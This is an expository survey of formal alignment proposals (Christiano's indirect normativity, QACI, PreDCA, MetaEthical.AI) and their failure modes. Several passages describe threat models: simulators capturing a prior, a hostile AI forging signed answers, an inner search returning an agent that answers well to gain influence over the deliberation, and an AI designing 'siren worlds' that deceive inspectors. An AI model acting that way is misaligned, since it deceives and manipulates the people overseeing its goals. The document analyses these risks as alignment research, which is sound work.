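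Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly withdrew an earlier objection. He had believed that the universal prior handles evidence properly, so that if it gives weight to simulators, people should too. He now thinks the prior has a relevant defect because it does not include the assumption that its data come from a decision-maker's sensor rather than, say, the inside of a star. The ordinary explanation therefore needs bits to point to one sensor on an inhabited planet. An explanation that includes simulators can use a shorter pointer because simulators care only about decision-makers.

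Wyeth could not tell whether this saving exceeds the description length of the simulators' physics. The argument also requires a simple universe in which life evolves early enough for the date to have a short description, and whose inhabitants have great computing power and a strong interest in other universes. He guessed that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice, but one of his reasons does not apply to H. He notes that the simulation hypothesis loses weight as time passes without an intervention. This holds for a predictor that keeps receiving data, but H's recording ends before the deliberation begins, so no later observation could reveal that somebody else is typing.

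Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai that depends on the number of reconstructions. Suppose that a civilisation with the same physics as ours runs a trillion reconstructions of our planet, each with about as short a description as the original. Together they have a trillion times the original's weight. The extra weight matters if H is a weighted mixture of all the programs that fit the recording. If H is the single shortest program, a trillion copies count no more than one, but a difference of one bit in length is then enough to determine which program is selected.

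David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem can arise without the universal prior, in any system that tries to predict its own observations. Such a system might conclude that most situations like its own occur in simulations, and then predict whatever the simulators would want to show it. He recommends weighting each possibility by how much is at stake, since a decision usually affects far more in an unsimulated world. He also thinks the problem probably won't matter in practice in the near or intermediate term. His remedy is hard to apply to H, because the definition selects a program by length alone.

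Both sides of this debate rely on long chains of guesses, and nobody has proved either one right. This uncertainty is a more serious problem for a definition than for a predictor, because engineers can test a predictor and replace it. The designers of U cannot run the search for H and inspect the result, so they would need an argument that rules out capture.

### Changing the criterion or the recording

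One possible remedy is to penalise running time, since programs that simulate universes are slow. The speed prior, as Xu describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If simulating the universe takes 10^200 steps and simulating the brain takes 10^25, the penalties are about 664 and 83 bits. The difference of 581 bits is trivial beside a gap in length of nearly 10^13 bits. The penalty could be large enough if the universe program has to simulate quantum physics exactly, because the known general methods take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the system. But the simulators might live in a universe with simpler physics.

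A fixed limit on running time would be stricter, and the designers could set it high enough to simulate a brain but far too low to simulate a universe. One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers such limits and points out that a predictor restricted to fast programs still has a bound on its total error. Another replied that this bound does not stop a program from predicting accurately for a long time and then making one false prediction that serves a purpose. The bound is even less useful for H, because it doesn't cover what H types after the data run out. Xu also mentions an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs are not necessarily safe. A fast program might search for another program and run it, and the one it finds could be slower than necessary and use the extra time for something else.

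A review posted below Xu's article goes further, arguing that changing the measure of simplicity would not remove the problem. According to the reviewer, the problem comes from using hypotheses that refer directly to an agent's own inputs. Each such hypothesis needs extra rules to connect a world to those inputs, and these rules can be shorter for the simulators' hypothesis. On this view, any sufficiently powerful agent that reasons with such hypotheses is vulnerable, whether or not it uses the universal prior.

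Xu also considers making the programming language depend on precise historical data, so that simulators cannot predict which programs will count as short. He notes that this assumes a precise history is hard for them to simulate. This assumption looks doubtful for H, because simulators who can reproduce a detailed brain scan have presumably simulated the history that led to it, including the designers' choice of language.

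More data would help eliminate inaccurate models of the person, as in Christiano's reply about fragility, but not programs that already reproduce every bit. It could even put the brain model at a greater disadvantage, because a brain model cannot predict random noise in the scanner. Each new hour of recording adds noise that the brain model's program has to list, while a program that simulates a deterministic universe generates the noise along with everything else.

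The designers could also make a white-box scan, which records the person's brain activity as well as their typing. This would rule out programs that imitate the typing by unrelated means, since they would not reproduce the brain activity. The scan could still be matched by a simulation of the whole universe, which includes the person's neurons, or by simulators who copy the scan.

A scan would be more useful if the designers also restricted the form of the program. They could require H to be a network of simulated neurons with connections taken from the scan, which would rule out a universe program, however short. *Hazards for formal specifications* says that more specific models of computation might remove some of the hazards, but does not expect them to solve the problem in general. The designers would then have to decide which features of neurons matter to thought and write them into the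 definition, although they had used a recording to avoid describing a person in physical terms.

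## Locating a question and its answer: the QACI proposal

Christiano's recording has to contain a lot of information about the person, because a program must reconstruct the person from it. A recording can also be used just to locate a person. If a file exists at only one place in the history of the universe, a definition can use it to refer to that place, and so to whoever was sitting at the computer, even if the file contains only noise.

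QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, uses a file in this way. Tamsin Leake proposed it and made it the main agenda of the European non-profit research group announced in *Orthogonal* (2023). Leake and Julia Persson published the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023). Leake also explained the mathematics more gradually in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* (2023), a conversation between anime characters.

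The designers fill a large file on somebody's computer with random bits. This file is the question, and the person opens it at once. In reality they will see noise and have nothing to answer. If the file had contained readable text, they would have spent about a week on it and then saved an answer in another file. The AI's goal depends on the counterfactual answer, which is what the person would have saved if the question file had contained a certain message. The time between the two files is called the interval.

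QACI starts from a program that simulates the whole universe, the kind of program that the search for H could find instead of a brain model. QACI therefore doesn't have to model the person separately from the room, and the answer can draw on books, colleagues and ordinary computers. But such a program has no built-in way to change what appears on the screen or to recognise a reply, and most of QACI's mathematics is an attempt to define these two operations.

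### The published mathematics

A blob is a string of data that the mathematics must locate inside a model of the world. Besides the question, q, the designers prepare two large blobs called observations, μ1 and μ2, to help single out our world. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, a copy of a language model, the AI's own code and a full explanation of QACI. The designers would make μ1 before the question, and μ2 after the question but before they start the AI. In outline, the definition looks like this:

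```
for each possible universe α, weighted by simplicity:
    for each hint ξ about how data are stored, weighted by simplicity:

        find a place where the universe contains μ1
        find a later place where it contains μ2
        find a place between them where it contains q

        put a new question there instead of q
        find the person's answer in the future of the altered world
        read the answer as a formula that scores the AI's actions

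combine all the scoring formulas, by weight, into Score
```

The formal goal, Score, gives every possible action a number between 0 and 1, and the AI returns the action it guesses will score highest.

A world-state, ω, is a complete description of a world at one moment. The symbol α stands for a universe's first world-state and the rules by which it develops. Simpler choices of α get more weight. Leake and Persson sketch a version in which every universe runs on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer that can carry out any quantum algorithm. One starting tape makes the machine compute our physics, whatever that turns out to be, so the designers don't have to write down the laws of nature.

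Moments within a universe are also weighted, and the moment after n steps of computation has a weight proportional to 1/(n+1)². If the weight halved at every step instead, a moment 10^60 steps after the beginning would have a weight of 2^(−10^60), and people living then would count for practically nothing. Under the inverse-square rule, its weight is about 10^(−120), which is tiny but far easier to offset elsewhere in the weighting. The rule also favours early moments over late ones, which matters when several world-states contain the same blob.

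A function called Loc finds the blobs. It considers pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a world-state into the blob, b, and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau). Program g assembles a world-state from τ and a blob, which may be a replacement, b′. The pair has to satisfy two conditions:

```
f(ω) = (b, τ)                  # f finds the blob in the original world
f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ)          # for every b′ of the same length, f finds
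                               # the replacement where g put it
```

A "place", written γ (gamma), is then a rule that turns any replacement blob into the corresponding altered world. This is an unusual notion of place, but it allows the definition to work without coordinates. Each place gets a weight, which Leake and Persson define roughly as follows:

```
weight of γ =  simplicity of f and g, given the hint ξ
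             × weight of ω in the period searched
             × average over all b′ of:
                   how much past ω shares with g(b′, τ)
                   ÷ (running time of g and f)
```

If several pairs or world-states lead to the same place, their weights add up. The hint ξ might describe how a particular laptop stores its memory, so each search needs to specify only a date and a range of memory. The size of τ, which has to hold the rest of the universe, carries no penalty. For each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the matching world-states with the highest weight, which should be the earliest. The total weight of all places for one blob measures how easy the blob is to find, and it is usually far below 1.

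### A world of five bits

A toy world of five cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, shows what can go wrong. Cells 1 and 2 are the question file, cell 3 records a habit of the person, and cells 4 and 5 are the answer file, which starts as 00. Two coin tosses fill the question file, and the person then reads it and writes an answer. If cell 3 contains 0, the person copies the question, and if it contains 1, the person writes the opposite of each bit. Suppose cell 3 has always contained 1 and the coins produce the question 10. The world-state is then 10100, and the person will answer 01.

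One pair of programs reads and replaces cells 1 and 2. Another pair reads and replaces cells 3 and 4, which also happen to contain 10. Here is what each of them does with the four possible questions:

| Question inserted | Cells 1–2: altered world | Answer | Cells 3–4: altered world | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00100 | 11 | 10000 | 10 |
| 01 | 01100 | 10 | 10010 | 10 |
| 10 (the original) | 10100 | 01 | 10100 | 01 |
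| 11 | 11100 | 00 | 10110 | 01 |

The pair that uses cells 1 and 2 gives the person's real answer to every question. The other pair gives garbage because it leaves the question file alone, changes the person's habit, and scribbles in the answer file. It still passes the test in Loc, since f always finds the replacement where g put it, and it is about as simple as the correct pair. The two pairs also agree on the original question, so what really happened doesn't distinguish them.

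Loc does catch a cruder failure, such as a program that returns 10 for the world-state 10100 and 00 for every other. That program fails as soon as g inserts a different question. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, said that extraction programs would return "garbage" in the immense majority of other worlds. The hope was that the correct ones would work often enough to outweigh the noise.

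The definition relies on the shared past to give less weight to the pair that uses cells 3 and 4. Before the coin tosses, cell 3 contained 1 and the answer file was empty. The tosses could have led to any of the four worlds in the left half of the table, but to only one in the right half, the original. If we count only the history before the tosses and assume equal simplicity and running time, the wrong place gets a quarter of the weight of the right one. With a random question of n bits, a similar mistake would get only 2^(−n) of the weight.

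A long question also prevents accidental matches. Two bits match a given pair of random cells one time in four, but a gigabyte of random data would almost never appear elsewhere by chance. A program could still pick an arbitrary stretch of data and use a stored key to convert it into q, but the key would be as long as q, which would reduce the program's weight. For this reason, Leake rejects letting the hint ξ borrow information from the observations, since a program could then take the observations from the hint instead of finding them in the world.

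The coins in the toy world correspond to a quantum random number generator. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. Another early post, *QACI*, pointed out that inserting a different question might just mean finding the branch where the generator produced that question.

The physics sketched in 2023 seems to depend on this. To decide how far one world-state lies in the future of another, the formula checks that the universe reaches the earlier state at some step and the later state at a subsequent one. It does not run an altered world forwards, so an altered world that the universe never reaches has no future in which to look for an answer. The person who answers is therefore in a real but extremely rare branch and has just watched a random number generator print a sentence in English.

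### Finding the answer and asking again

After the person in the toy world has answered the question 00, the world-state is 00111. The last two cells contain the correct answer, 11, but the first two contain 00, and the second and third contain 01. A search for "the answer" would find all of these pairs, and nothing so far specifies which one is the person's reply.

Leake and Persson require a signature to distinguish an answer that the person deliberately saved from the countless other strings in the universe. When the person finishes an answer, their computer combines it with the question and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random. The blob to be found is the hash followed by the answer. In the published version the hash has 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes, so stray data have practically no chance of containing the right one.

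The hash must be very hard to compute. Otherwise, f could compute the missing signature from any text it found. Leake and Persson want a hash that the designers can compute but the AI cannot, and that takes longer than the correct versions of f and g could run. These requirements are hard to meet together because the output of f includes τ, which describes the entire rest of the world. Even the correct f therefore takes an astronomical number of steps, and no ordinary calculation on one computer could take longer. They suggest a hash that requires a quantum computer, which might work because f and g are classical programs and could need exponentially more steps to simulate one. Even then, running time only divides the weight of a place. As with the speed prior, this penalty is small compared with a large difference in length, which here is the two billion bits needed to store a signature.

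Given the signature, QACI is a function that takes a question and returns the possible answers, each with a weight. The first question would be something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The definition treats each answer as an expression in a formal language and excludes any that are not valid mathematics.

Nobody could work out a good scoring of actions in a week, so the person can return an expression that contains a further question:

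```
QACI("This is the second interval. Here is what I worked out in the first: ...")
```

The value of this expression depends on what the same person would answer if they found these notes in the question file at the start of the same week. They would have no memory of the previous interval beyond these notes. They can add their own progress and pass everything on, so the reflection can continue over a long chain of weeks until the person returns a finished scoring function. They can also include a calculation of any length, and its result will appear in the next set of notes. This gives them much of what T provides in Christiano's definition.

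Every later question uses the same location as the first. The definition passes α, ξ and the location of q to the person's expression, because errors could accumulate if each step in the chain had to find the question again.

In earlier descriptions, the reflection ended in a utility function over worlds. Leake and Persson chose a scoring of actions instead because they did not see how a utility function helped. Different universes and locations will produce different scoring functions, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Before averaging, the definition rescales the answers for each location of q so that their weights add up to 1, which means a location keeps its influence even if the person there took a long and complicated route to an answer.

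### Whether a file is easier to point at than a diamond

A reader asked Orthogonal to try QACI on smaller problems, such as the diamond maximiser. Orthogonal replied that maximising diamond is harder than alignment because it would require a reference to diamond that holds under every change in physics, whereas QACI only has to find pieces of information that are causally related to a person. The drawback of QACI is that the person in the interval decides what the AI values, so if that person wanted diamonds, QACI would produce a diamond maximiser.

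A file is probably easier to find than diamond. The definition contains every bit of q, so we can check exactly whether a program extracts q from a world-state, whether the world consists of atoms, quantum fields or cells in a grid. No such check exists for diamond. A definition of diamond must also apply to everything the AI might ever build, whereas QACI has to find one file at one moment. That moment has passed by the time the AI starts, so the AI cannot tamper with it.

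But QACI also has to replace the file and leave the person as they were, and here the comparison is less favourable. The replacement must reach the screen. If g changed the copy on the disk after the computer had loaded the file into memory, the person would still be looking at the old question. Choosing the earliest match helps, since later copies then derive from the altered one. Still, the phrase "the same world with a different question" has to mean something in terms of the physics of α, and the definition replaces that meaning with simplicity, speed and a shared past. These stand-ins work in the five-bit world. Whether they would work in ours is a guess, and the definition still depends on the world in several ways:

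- The bits of q, μ1 and μ2 come from real files, and the designers have to make these files at the right times.
- The weights on possible universes have to favour ours, or at least those that contain the right person.
- The highest-weighted pairs f and g have to change the question and nothing else that matters.
- The signature, together with closeness in time, has to pick out what the person saved.

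One reader worried that counterfactuals are under-defined, so asking about increasingly strange ones would give strange results. Leake replied that they might be defined wrongly but would not be under-defined, since the formula always has some value. That is correct, but it helps only if the value is the intended one. The reader suggested that the AI should instead stay uncertain about which kind of counterfactual is right and be guided by how people would want it to reason. Leake thought an accurate definition would be enough, and that bringing human intentions into this part of the reasoning would be awkward.

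Leake is not very worried about locations that are wrong by accident, because their scoring functions should mostly be noise and those from correct locations could outweigh them. Deliberate forgeries are more serious. A distant civilisation might produce copies of q attached to intervals of its own, just as simulators might capture the universal prior in order to control H.

The randomness of q may give little protection against forgery. If the designers generate n random bits, q appears in about 2^(−n) of the resulting branches. A civilisation that generates n bits with its own quantum device also gets q in about 2^(−n) of its branches, and it can prepare a false interval that runs in all of them. A longer question makes the real and forged versions rarer by the same factor. The observations are meant to favour our world, but Leake lists whether superintelligences could forge those too as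 an open problem. When a reader of an earlier version suggested that aliens might fake the whole scenario, Leake was not confident of having an answer but thought cryptography might be part of one.

Forgeries could also come from Earth. A hostile AI released after the altered question could fill its surroundings with signed answers that suit its own aims. Loc's preference for the earliest match should exclude most of these if the person answers first. It doesn't help if the hostile AI appears during the week, a case included in the published list of open problems. *QACI* had called for the mathematics to require that the answer come before the AI. The published formula applies this order to the original question and μ2, but has no such condition for the answers to altered questions.

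As a final defence, Leake and Persson consider replacing the weighted average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which should reduce what a scoring function gains by threatening the others. If this works, forgers would have less influence, but still some.

### Reading values off an agent's structure

Two ideas in QACI come from PreDCA, a protocol by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy: searching for the user within a model of the whole universe, and relying on the user as they were before the AI started. Unlike in QACI, the search in PreDCA is for a program instead of a file, and the user does not answer any questions.

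It builds on the theory in Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An agent in this theory has joint hypotheses about computations and physical states, and different hypotheses can use different sets of physical states. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. If a human mind is a computation, the AI could detect it without first learning which arrangements of matter are brains.

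The letters of PreDCA stand for three steps:

1. Precursor detection finds the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. They include the person who pressed the start button, but perhaps also their cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded.
2. Classification tries to pick the intended user from this crowd.
3. Assistance works out the user's utility function and maximises it.

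The first and last steps both need a measure of how well a program pursues a given goal. PreDCA compares the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with policies drawn at random. The measure is the probability that a random policy scores at least as well as the program on a candidate utility function U. A value of one in a million indicates a capable agent with that goal, while a value of one half suggests that the program isn't pursuing U. The measure must also favour simple utility functions, because any behaviour looks perfect if U rewards exactly that behaviour.

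PreDCA avoids some of QACI's difficulties. It needs no altered files, and harming the user after the AI starts would not change which programs were running beforehand. Kosoy also argues that a program gives more information about unfamiliar situations than a list of someone's past actions. Simulators remain a concern. One version counts any agent below a certain threshold as a user, and a critic observed that simulators might arrange for themselves, but not the real user, to fall below it. Kosoy's own main worries include major conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor.

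June Ku's MetaEthical.AI makes stronger assumptions about what values are. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. For each brain, it looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes in structure, compresses the brain's behaviour well, and interprets the person charitably, as broadly rational. It then assigns meanings to the parts of the algorithm. The simplest mental states refer to their own sensory input, and more complex ones refer to things in the world through logical and causal descriptions, such as "the cause of this sensation". The resulting algorithm includes the standards a person uses to decide what to value, and Ku's goal function works out which values those standards lead to.

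One critic doubted that a brain alone could determine what its owner wants. A thermostat contains a metal strip that opens or closes a switch, and nobody can tell the thermostat's target temperature without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that a very simple system refers only to its own sensory states, and that a mind comes to refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes those states. Even if that is right, MetaEthical.AI must start with a causal model and with knowledge of which parts of the model are human brains. It therefore assumes a solution to much of the grounding problem that QACI's files are meant to solve.

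### How much to assume about values

Kosoy defended the general idea of inferring values in an exchange with Christiano. She imagined humans studying the Zerg, an alien species whose values and biases differ from ours. If the Zerg cooperated, thousands of brilliant people working for generations would presumably come to understand what the Zerg valued, and they could then do the same for other species. This would resemble the discovery of physical laws, a process that the universal prior describes mathematically. Kosoy concluded that a similar description should exist for the discovery of values. She found it implausible that one mind's values could be unknowable in principle to every other kind of mind.

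Christiano agreed that a good utility function exists and that observing people is the way to find it, but he doubted that it could be inferred directly from their behaviour. A person might consist of several processes with different goals. Their preferences might change over time, depend on the options available, or conflict with their preferences about their own preferences, a conflict that only further reflection would settle. In each of these cases, there is no fixed goal that the person is imperfectly pursuing.

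Kosoy replied that a utility function need only describe how people should choose. When people notice a bias in their own behaviour, they usually say they made a stupid mistake, which implies a standard they failed to meet. Christiano then asked about a committee whose members disagree. Kosoy cited a mathematical result that if no change to the committee's policy would help one member without hurting another, the committee acts as though it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. An observer could therefore infer that sum. But hardly any real committee has reached such an efficient compromise, and Christiano thought that assuming one dodged the difficulty. He saw no way to find out what the members would agree on except to work out how they would deliberate.

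Wei Dai complicated the Zerg example by supposing that the Zerg's values depend on philosophical problems they have not solved. He listed several ways to proceed, such as waiting for the Zerg to solve them, learning their philosophy, or simulating some of them until they reached an answer. Kosoy said that the last was closest to what she had in mind. In her example, the Zerg consider red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, and they disagree about blue cubes. If they would eventually decide that blue cubes are sacred, an AI that could predict this should already value blue cubes. The two approaches are similar here, because the inferred values already include the result of a deliberation.

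Kosoy thought her route had a practical advantage because engineers could create many artificial agents with known goals, train a system to infer those goals, and then apply it to humans. Christiano's simulated person, by contrast, would be an arbitrary program of enormous length with no known structure for an AI to exploit. Christiano doubted that training on simple agents would carry over to people, who are far more complex than anything the engineers could generate. He also argued that an AI could have a full description of a utility function and still be unable to evaluate it. For example, people might object to outputs that contain hidden messages, even though no efficient test can distinguish those messages from random data.

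Wei Dai also told Ku that he liked Christiano's 2012 definition because it assumes less than Ku's about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. If Ku's theory of value is mistaken, the mistake becomes part of the goal, whereas the people in Christiano's definition can discover that a theory is wrong and replace it. Wei Dai also thought that a person's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on the status games they play, so their basic norms may not determine a single answer.

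Ku regarded this as a greater problem for Christiano, because simulating the whole person preserves every bias along with the ability to reason. The simulated people might become wiser, but they might also become entrenched in their blind spots, slowly go insane in circumstances no human has ever faced, or develop values that no longer resemble the original person's. Ku would rather extrapolate only the correct reasoning. That requires a theory that can separate correct reasoning from the rest of the mind before anyone has deliberated, and Wei Dai wanted to avoid assuming we have one.

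## Designing the hypothetical deliberation

Simulated people may grow wiser or slowly go insane, depending partly on the environment they think in. Lukas Gloor, who writes about the foundations of ethics, divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the options open to the person) and a strategy (how the person uses them). The designers of a formal goal control the environment. They choose whom to simulate, what the computer can do, what text goes on the opening screen and what counts as an answer. They can influence the strategy only through instructions and tools.

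In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's definition, one participant advised against over-engineering the environment. The simulated people would be doing basic philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do, so the participant thought the designers should focus on safeguards that encourage good research and prevent disasters. But even a simple environment involves choices that could matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that people have favourite physical settings for thinking. Its author likes a walk or a couch to lie face down on, neither of which a text terminal provides.

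### Who deliberates

One reader was sure that a village fool would fail at the task and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Nobody has ever had to found a civilisation of researchers from a text terminal, so there is no good way to measure this. Another reader asked what would happen if the system simulated Hitler. The designers choose whom to record, so this shouldn't happen by accident, but everyone else would have to trust their choice. A founder with cruel values would meet no opposition, and nobody could tell what those values were by looking at the number they submitted.

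*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to having a single "philosopher-sovereign" and suggests simulating many people, perhaps everyone, and looking for a consensus. This would make the proposal more like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. It would also require a recording of each person and a rule for combining their answers. If the rule demands unanimity, one stubborn member can leave U without a value. If it takes the average of a hundred numbers between 0 and 1, no member can move the result by more than 0.01, but averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that the members share.

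A group can catch mistakes that one person would miss, but it can also pressure its members into agreeing. The status games that worried Wei Dai could make members want to freeze their moral views against further reflection, and a simulated community might do so in its first week. Its output would look the same as if it had agreed after centuries of good argument. The founder could reduce this risk by running several communities in isolation and comparing their conclusions. An unlimited computer could easily run the extra communities, but the comparison wouldn't expose an error that they all shared.

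### How long, and what ends it

A longer deliberation gives people more time to learn, but it also gives their values more time to change in ways the original person would reject, which researchers call value drift. Suppose each year carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of irreversible drift. The risk is about 10% over a century and more than 99% over 5,000 years. But if the community learns to halve the annual risk every century, the total risk never exceeds about 18%, no matter how long the deliberation lasts. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the length of the deliberation may matter less than how quickly people learn to protect their values.

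QACI's week-long intervals limit drift and leave no time for resentment to build up, but drift can still occur through the notes passed from one week to the next. A reader with only a few days may miss a persuasive mistake in the notes and refine it before passing it on. Some understanding also comes from thinking about a question for decades, and it may not be possible to write down.

In Christiano's definition, the same person can keep deliberating indefinitely, in whatever pleasant surroundings they create. The reader who had raised the worry about a resentful prisoner replied that someone with complete control over their surroundings might begin by creating an attractive companion. They might end up wireheading, which means stimulating their own feelings of reward directly instead of doing anything worthwhile, and put off the question forever. The reader also doubted that the designers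 could supply safer entertainment, since it might distract the person from the problem or change their values.

Delay by itself does little harm. The deliberation is a mathematical object, so a good answer after a million years of leisure would be as useful as a prompt one, though harder to predict. If no answer ever comes, the definition can set U to zero. Then, as long as the AI's actions don't affect whether the people finish, the histories in which they never finish add nothing to the expected utility of any action, and the AI would choose based on the histories that do end. Pleasure is more dangerous than delay if it changes what the founder cares about, because the founder may then submit an answer that rewards the AI for the wrong things.

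Limiting the number of exchanges between H and T would guarantee that the deliberation ends, provided that T always responds. It would also give the people a deadline. The reader who worried about entertainment thought that even ending the simulation when the person answers could make them dwell on their approaching death. It would also give them a reason to delay answering. The designers could promise that life continues after the answer, which would be true in a sense, because H and T determine the later exchanges too. Whether the promise would comfort anyone depends on what they think of lives that exist only as mathematics.

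If the designers set no limit on the deliberation, the people in it have to recognise when they are done. Gloor doubts that the right time to stop will be obvious. More information and time don't change what it feels like to weigh one value against another, so people might go on making difficult judgement calls with no sign that they were reasoning correctly. He contrasts conservative strategies, which protect some convictions from the start, with open-minded ones, which postpone commitment. An open-minded strategy has to become more conservative eventually or it never produces an answer, but he sees no correct time for the change. People risk preserving a mistake if they commit early and losing a conviction they had good reason to keep if they wait.

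The people could instead wait until their views stop changing. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers it plausible that a simulated mind's moral philosophy would stabilize in the long run, though this could depend on details such as periodic stress tests in the environment. But stable views need not be right. The post compares all possible utility functions to a landscape with the best one at the highest point. People who settle on a lower hill may stay there for good unless the highest point is visible to them, like a beacon. Its author would not bet the future of sentient life on that being the case.

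The time people need also depends on the form of the answer. They would have to settle nearly every question about what is valuable to judge every possible world, as Arbital's definition of utility requires, but far fewer to judge whether one AI should hand control to a safer design. The narrower question allows a shorter deliberation with less drift, but its answer covers only the AI's next step.

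### Sensitivity to early choices

The founder's first decisions shape the environment in which they make all later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions. The reader who raised this problem added that building a whole environment might change the founder's character, as an untested psychedelic drug might.

The effect on U depends on how the definition treats chance. Suppose U is an average over possible histories of the exchange, and the people end up rewarding only action A in half of them and only action B in the other half. Both actions then have an expected utility of 0.5, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. If some action C would earn 0.8 in every history, the AI chooses C, so averaging can turn disagreement into compromise. If H is deterministic, a single history determines U, and nobody can tell from the output that a different first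 morning would have reversed the result.

The reader conceded that the result might still be good enough, and thought it should be possible, under ideal conditions, to test whether such a goal passes basic sanity checks. For example, designers could give similar groups of real people the same moral question and tools for a few months, then see whether their answers agree. This would expose failures that develop quickly, such as boredom or bullying, but it would provide little evidence about what happens after a thousand years, or after the participants begin to modify their own minds.

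### Tools that find the wrong thing

A user with unlimited computing power can ask T for something very dangerous. For example, a founder who wants help might search through all short programs for one that answers hard questions well. The search could return a capable agent that has its own goals and answers well in order to gain influence. The agent couldn't reach our world directly, but it could choose U if it persuaded the people in the deliberation or gained control of the terminal.

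The 2012 discussion treated accidentally creating a hostile AI inside the simulation as a serious risk. One reader who had worried about the safety of T accepted that people with infinite resources would probably manage, as long as they didn't create such an AI first. The participant who wanted a simple environment saw this as an ordinary AI safety problem inside the simulation, and would apply the same caution to simulating the outer AI, which has U as its goal. The people could refuse to run any program they don't understand, and they have unlimited time to understand it, but the founder would have to adopt this rule before finding out why it matters.

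A search can go wrong even when it doesn't find an agent. Stuart Armstrong explained how in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), which names Christiano's indirect normativity as an inspiration. He begins with an evil AI that designs future worlds for people to inspect and will create whichever one they approve. The people's values, their standards and every method they know for uncovering hidden problems are together much simpler than a whole future universe, so the AI can design a world that passes every check but hides terrible suffering where nobody would think to look. Armstrong calls this a siren world. He imagines that its inspectors might feel they understood their own values better the longer they looked, because each doubt would end up seeming to confirm that the world was good.

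The evil AI only serves to show that such worlds are possible. If they are, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find them without anybody having designed them. Even if good worlds greatly outnumber siren worlds, which need extra machinery to hide their horrors, Armstrong argues that a search for the best-looking world favours a third kind, the marketing world. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress an inspector, though it needn't hide any evil. He compares a population of independent, happy people with a population of puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel anything. The controller can raise the puppets' score on any test of happiness, while the independent people don't devote their lives to showing a hypothetical observer that they are happy. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the search then finds worlds that pass those too.

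Armstrong proposes searching less hard. The people could choose at random among the worlds they judge acceptable, instead of choosing the best-looking one. A commenter suggested going through worlds in some order and taking the first acceptable one. To see why this might work, suppose that one random world in a billion is good, and that one in 10^15 is a marketing world, a bad world that looks better than any good one. A trillion random worlds would include about a thousand good ones, and the best-looking world would have about a 0.1% chance of being a marketing world. Among 10^17 worlds, the best-looking one would almost certainly be a marketing world. Someone who takes the first acceptable world has about a one in a million chance of getting a marketing world, no matter how long the list is.

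Another way to limit the search is to consider only worlds that could result from realistic decisions. With 25 yes-or-no decisions there are 2^25 possible futures, or about 33.5 million. Armstrong thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself aims to pass the inspection.

All of these remedies depend on fakes being rare among the worlds that people examine. Fakes may not be rare if people list worlds by the length of the programs that generate them, because some short programs may contain simulators who try to influence the search, as they might with the search for H. A search for arguments has the same problem, since the most persuasive of all possible essays on ethics is probably not the most accurate one.

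One commenter on Armstrong's post didn't see how a siren could seduce anyone, since nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes. That is a fair objection to the scenario as a danger for us, but it doesn't apply to the people in Christiano's definition, who have that power and may need to simulate universes to find Earth. Armstrong also had in mind a more ordinary case, in which an AI shows people the predicted consequences of a plan and asks them to approve it.

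### Whose interests the simulated people serve

Christiano pointed out that anyone given an apparently unlimited computer will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical. He said this discovery would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. His actual self might think that such people don't matter, but someone who seems to be one of them has reason to reconsider. The deliberation may therefore reach conclusions that the recorded person would never have reached in ordinary life, even if H is a perfect model and nobody has made a mistake.

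Another reader asked what would happen if people's considered values turned out to be largely selfish. The word "me" refers to whoever uses it, so a perfect copy of a selfish person cares about the copy. Suppose the designers record Alice, who wants above all to live for a very long time. The simulated Alice wants this for herself. She could choose to submit a high number only if the AI uses Earth's resources to run her simulation, which would leave the original Alice with nothing. The reader thought that any form of indirect normativity, including coherent extrapolated volition, would have trouble with selfish values.

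This outcome requires the simulated Alice to believe that she gains something when a physical computer runs her. If she thinks her life is just as real when it exists only as mathematics, she has nothing to ask of the AI. The designers could also record somebody generous, but generosity wouldn't fully prevent the problem. One participant noted that simulated people could greatly outnumber physical people, so an AI that gives everyone equal weight might neglect the physical ones. An impartial founder could accept that result as fair. The opening screen might ask the founder to answer on behalf of people in the physical world, though the mathematics wouldn't enforce this.

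An AI might run detailed simulations of people to estimate what they would decide, even though the definition doesn't require anyone to run the deliberation. If those simulations are conscious, the AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, a kind of wrong that Bostrom calls mind crime. The AI would also face questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether it may switch off a simulated person when identical copies are running elsewhere. Keeping every simulation running wouldn't avoid the problem, because that might waste resources that could do more good in other ways.

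### A procedure that we know how to break

Armstrong later argued more broadly that if we already know how a procedure might go wrong, we can't use its output as the definition of human values. He drew this conclusion from failures such as siren worlds, harmful social pressure, and people who become twisted in an environment meant to be ideal. We can discuss these failures from outside the procedure and argue about whether a given precaution would prevent them. A better theory of values might let designers include a check for failure in the definition.

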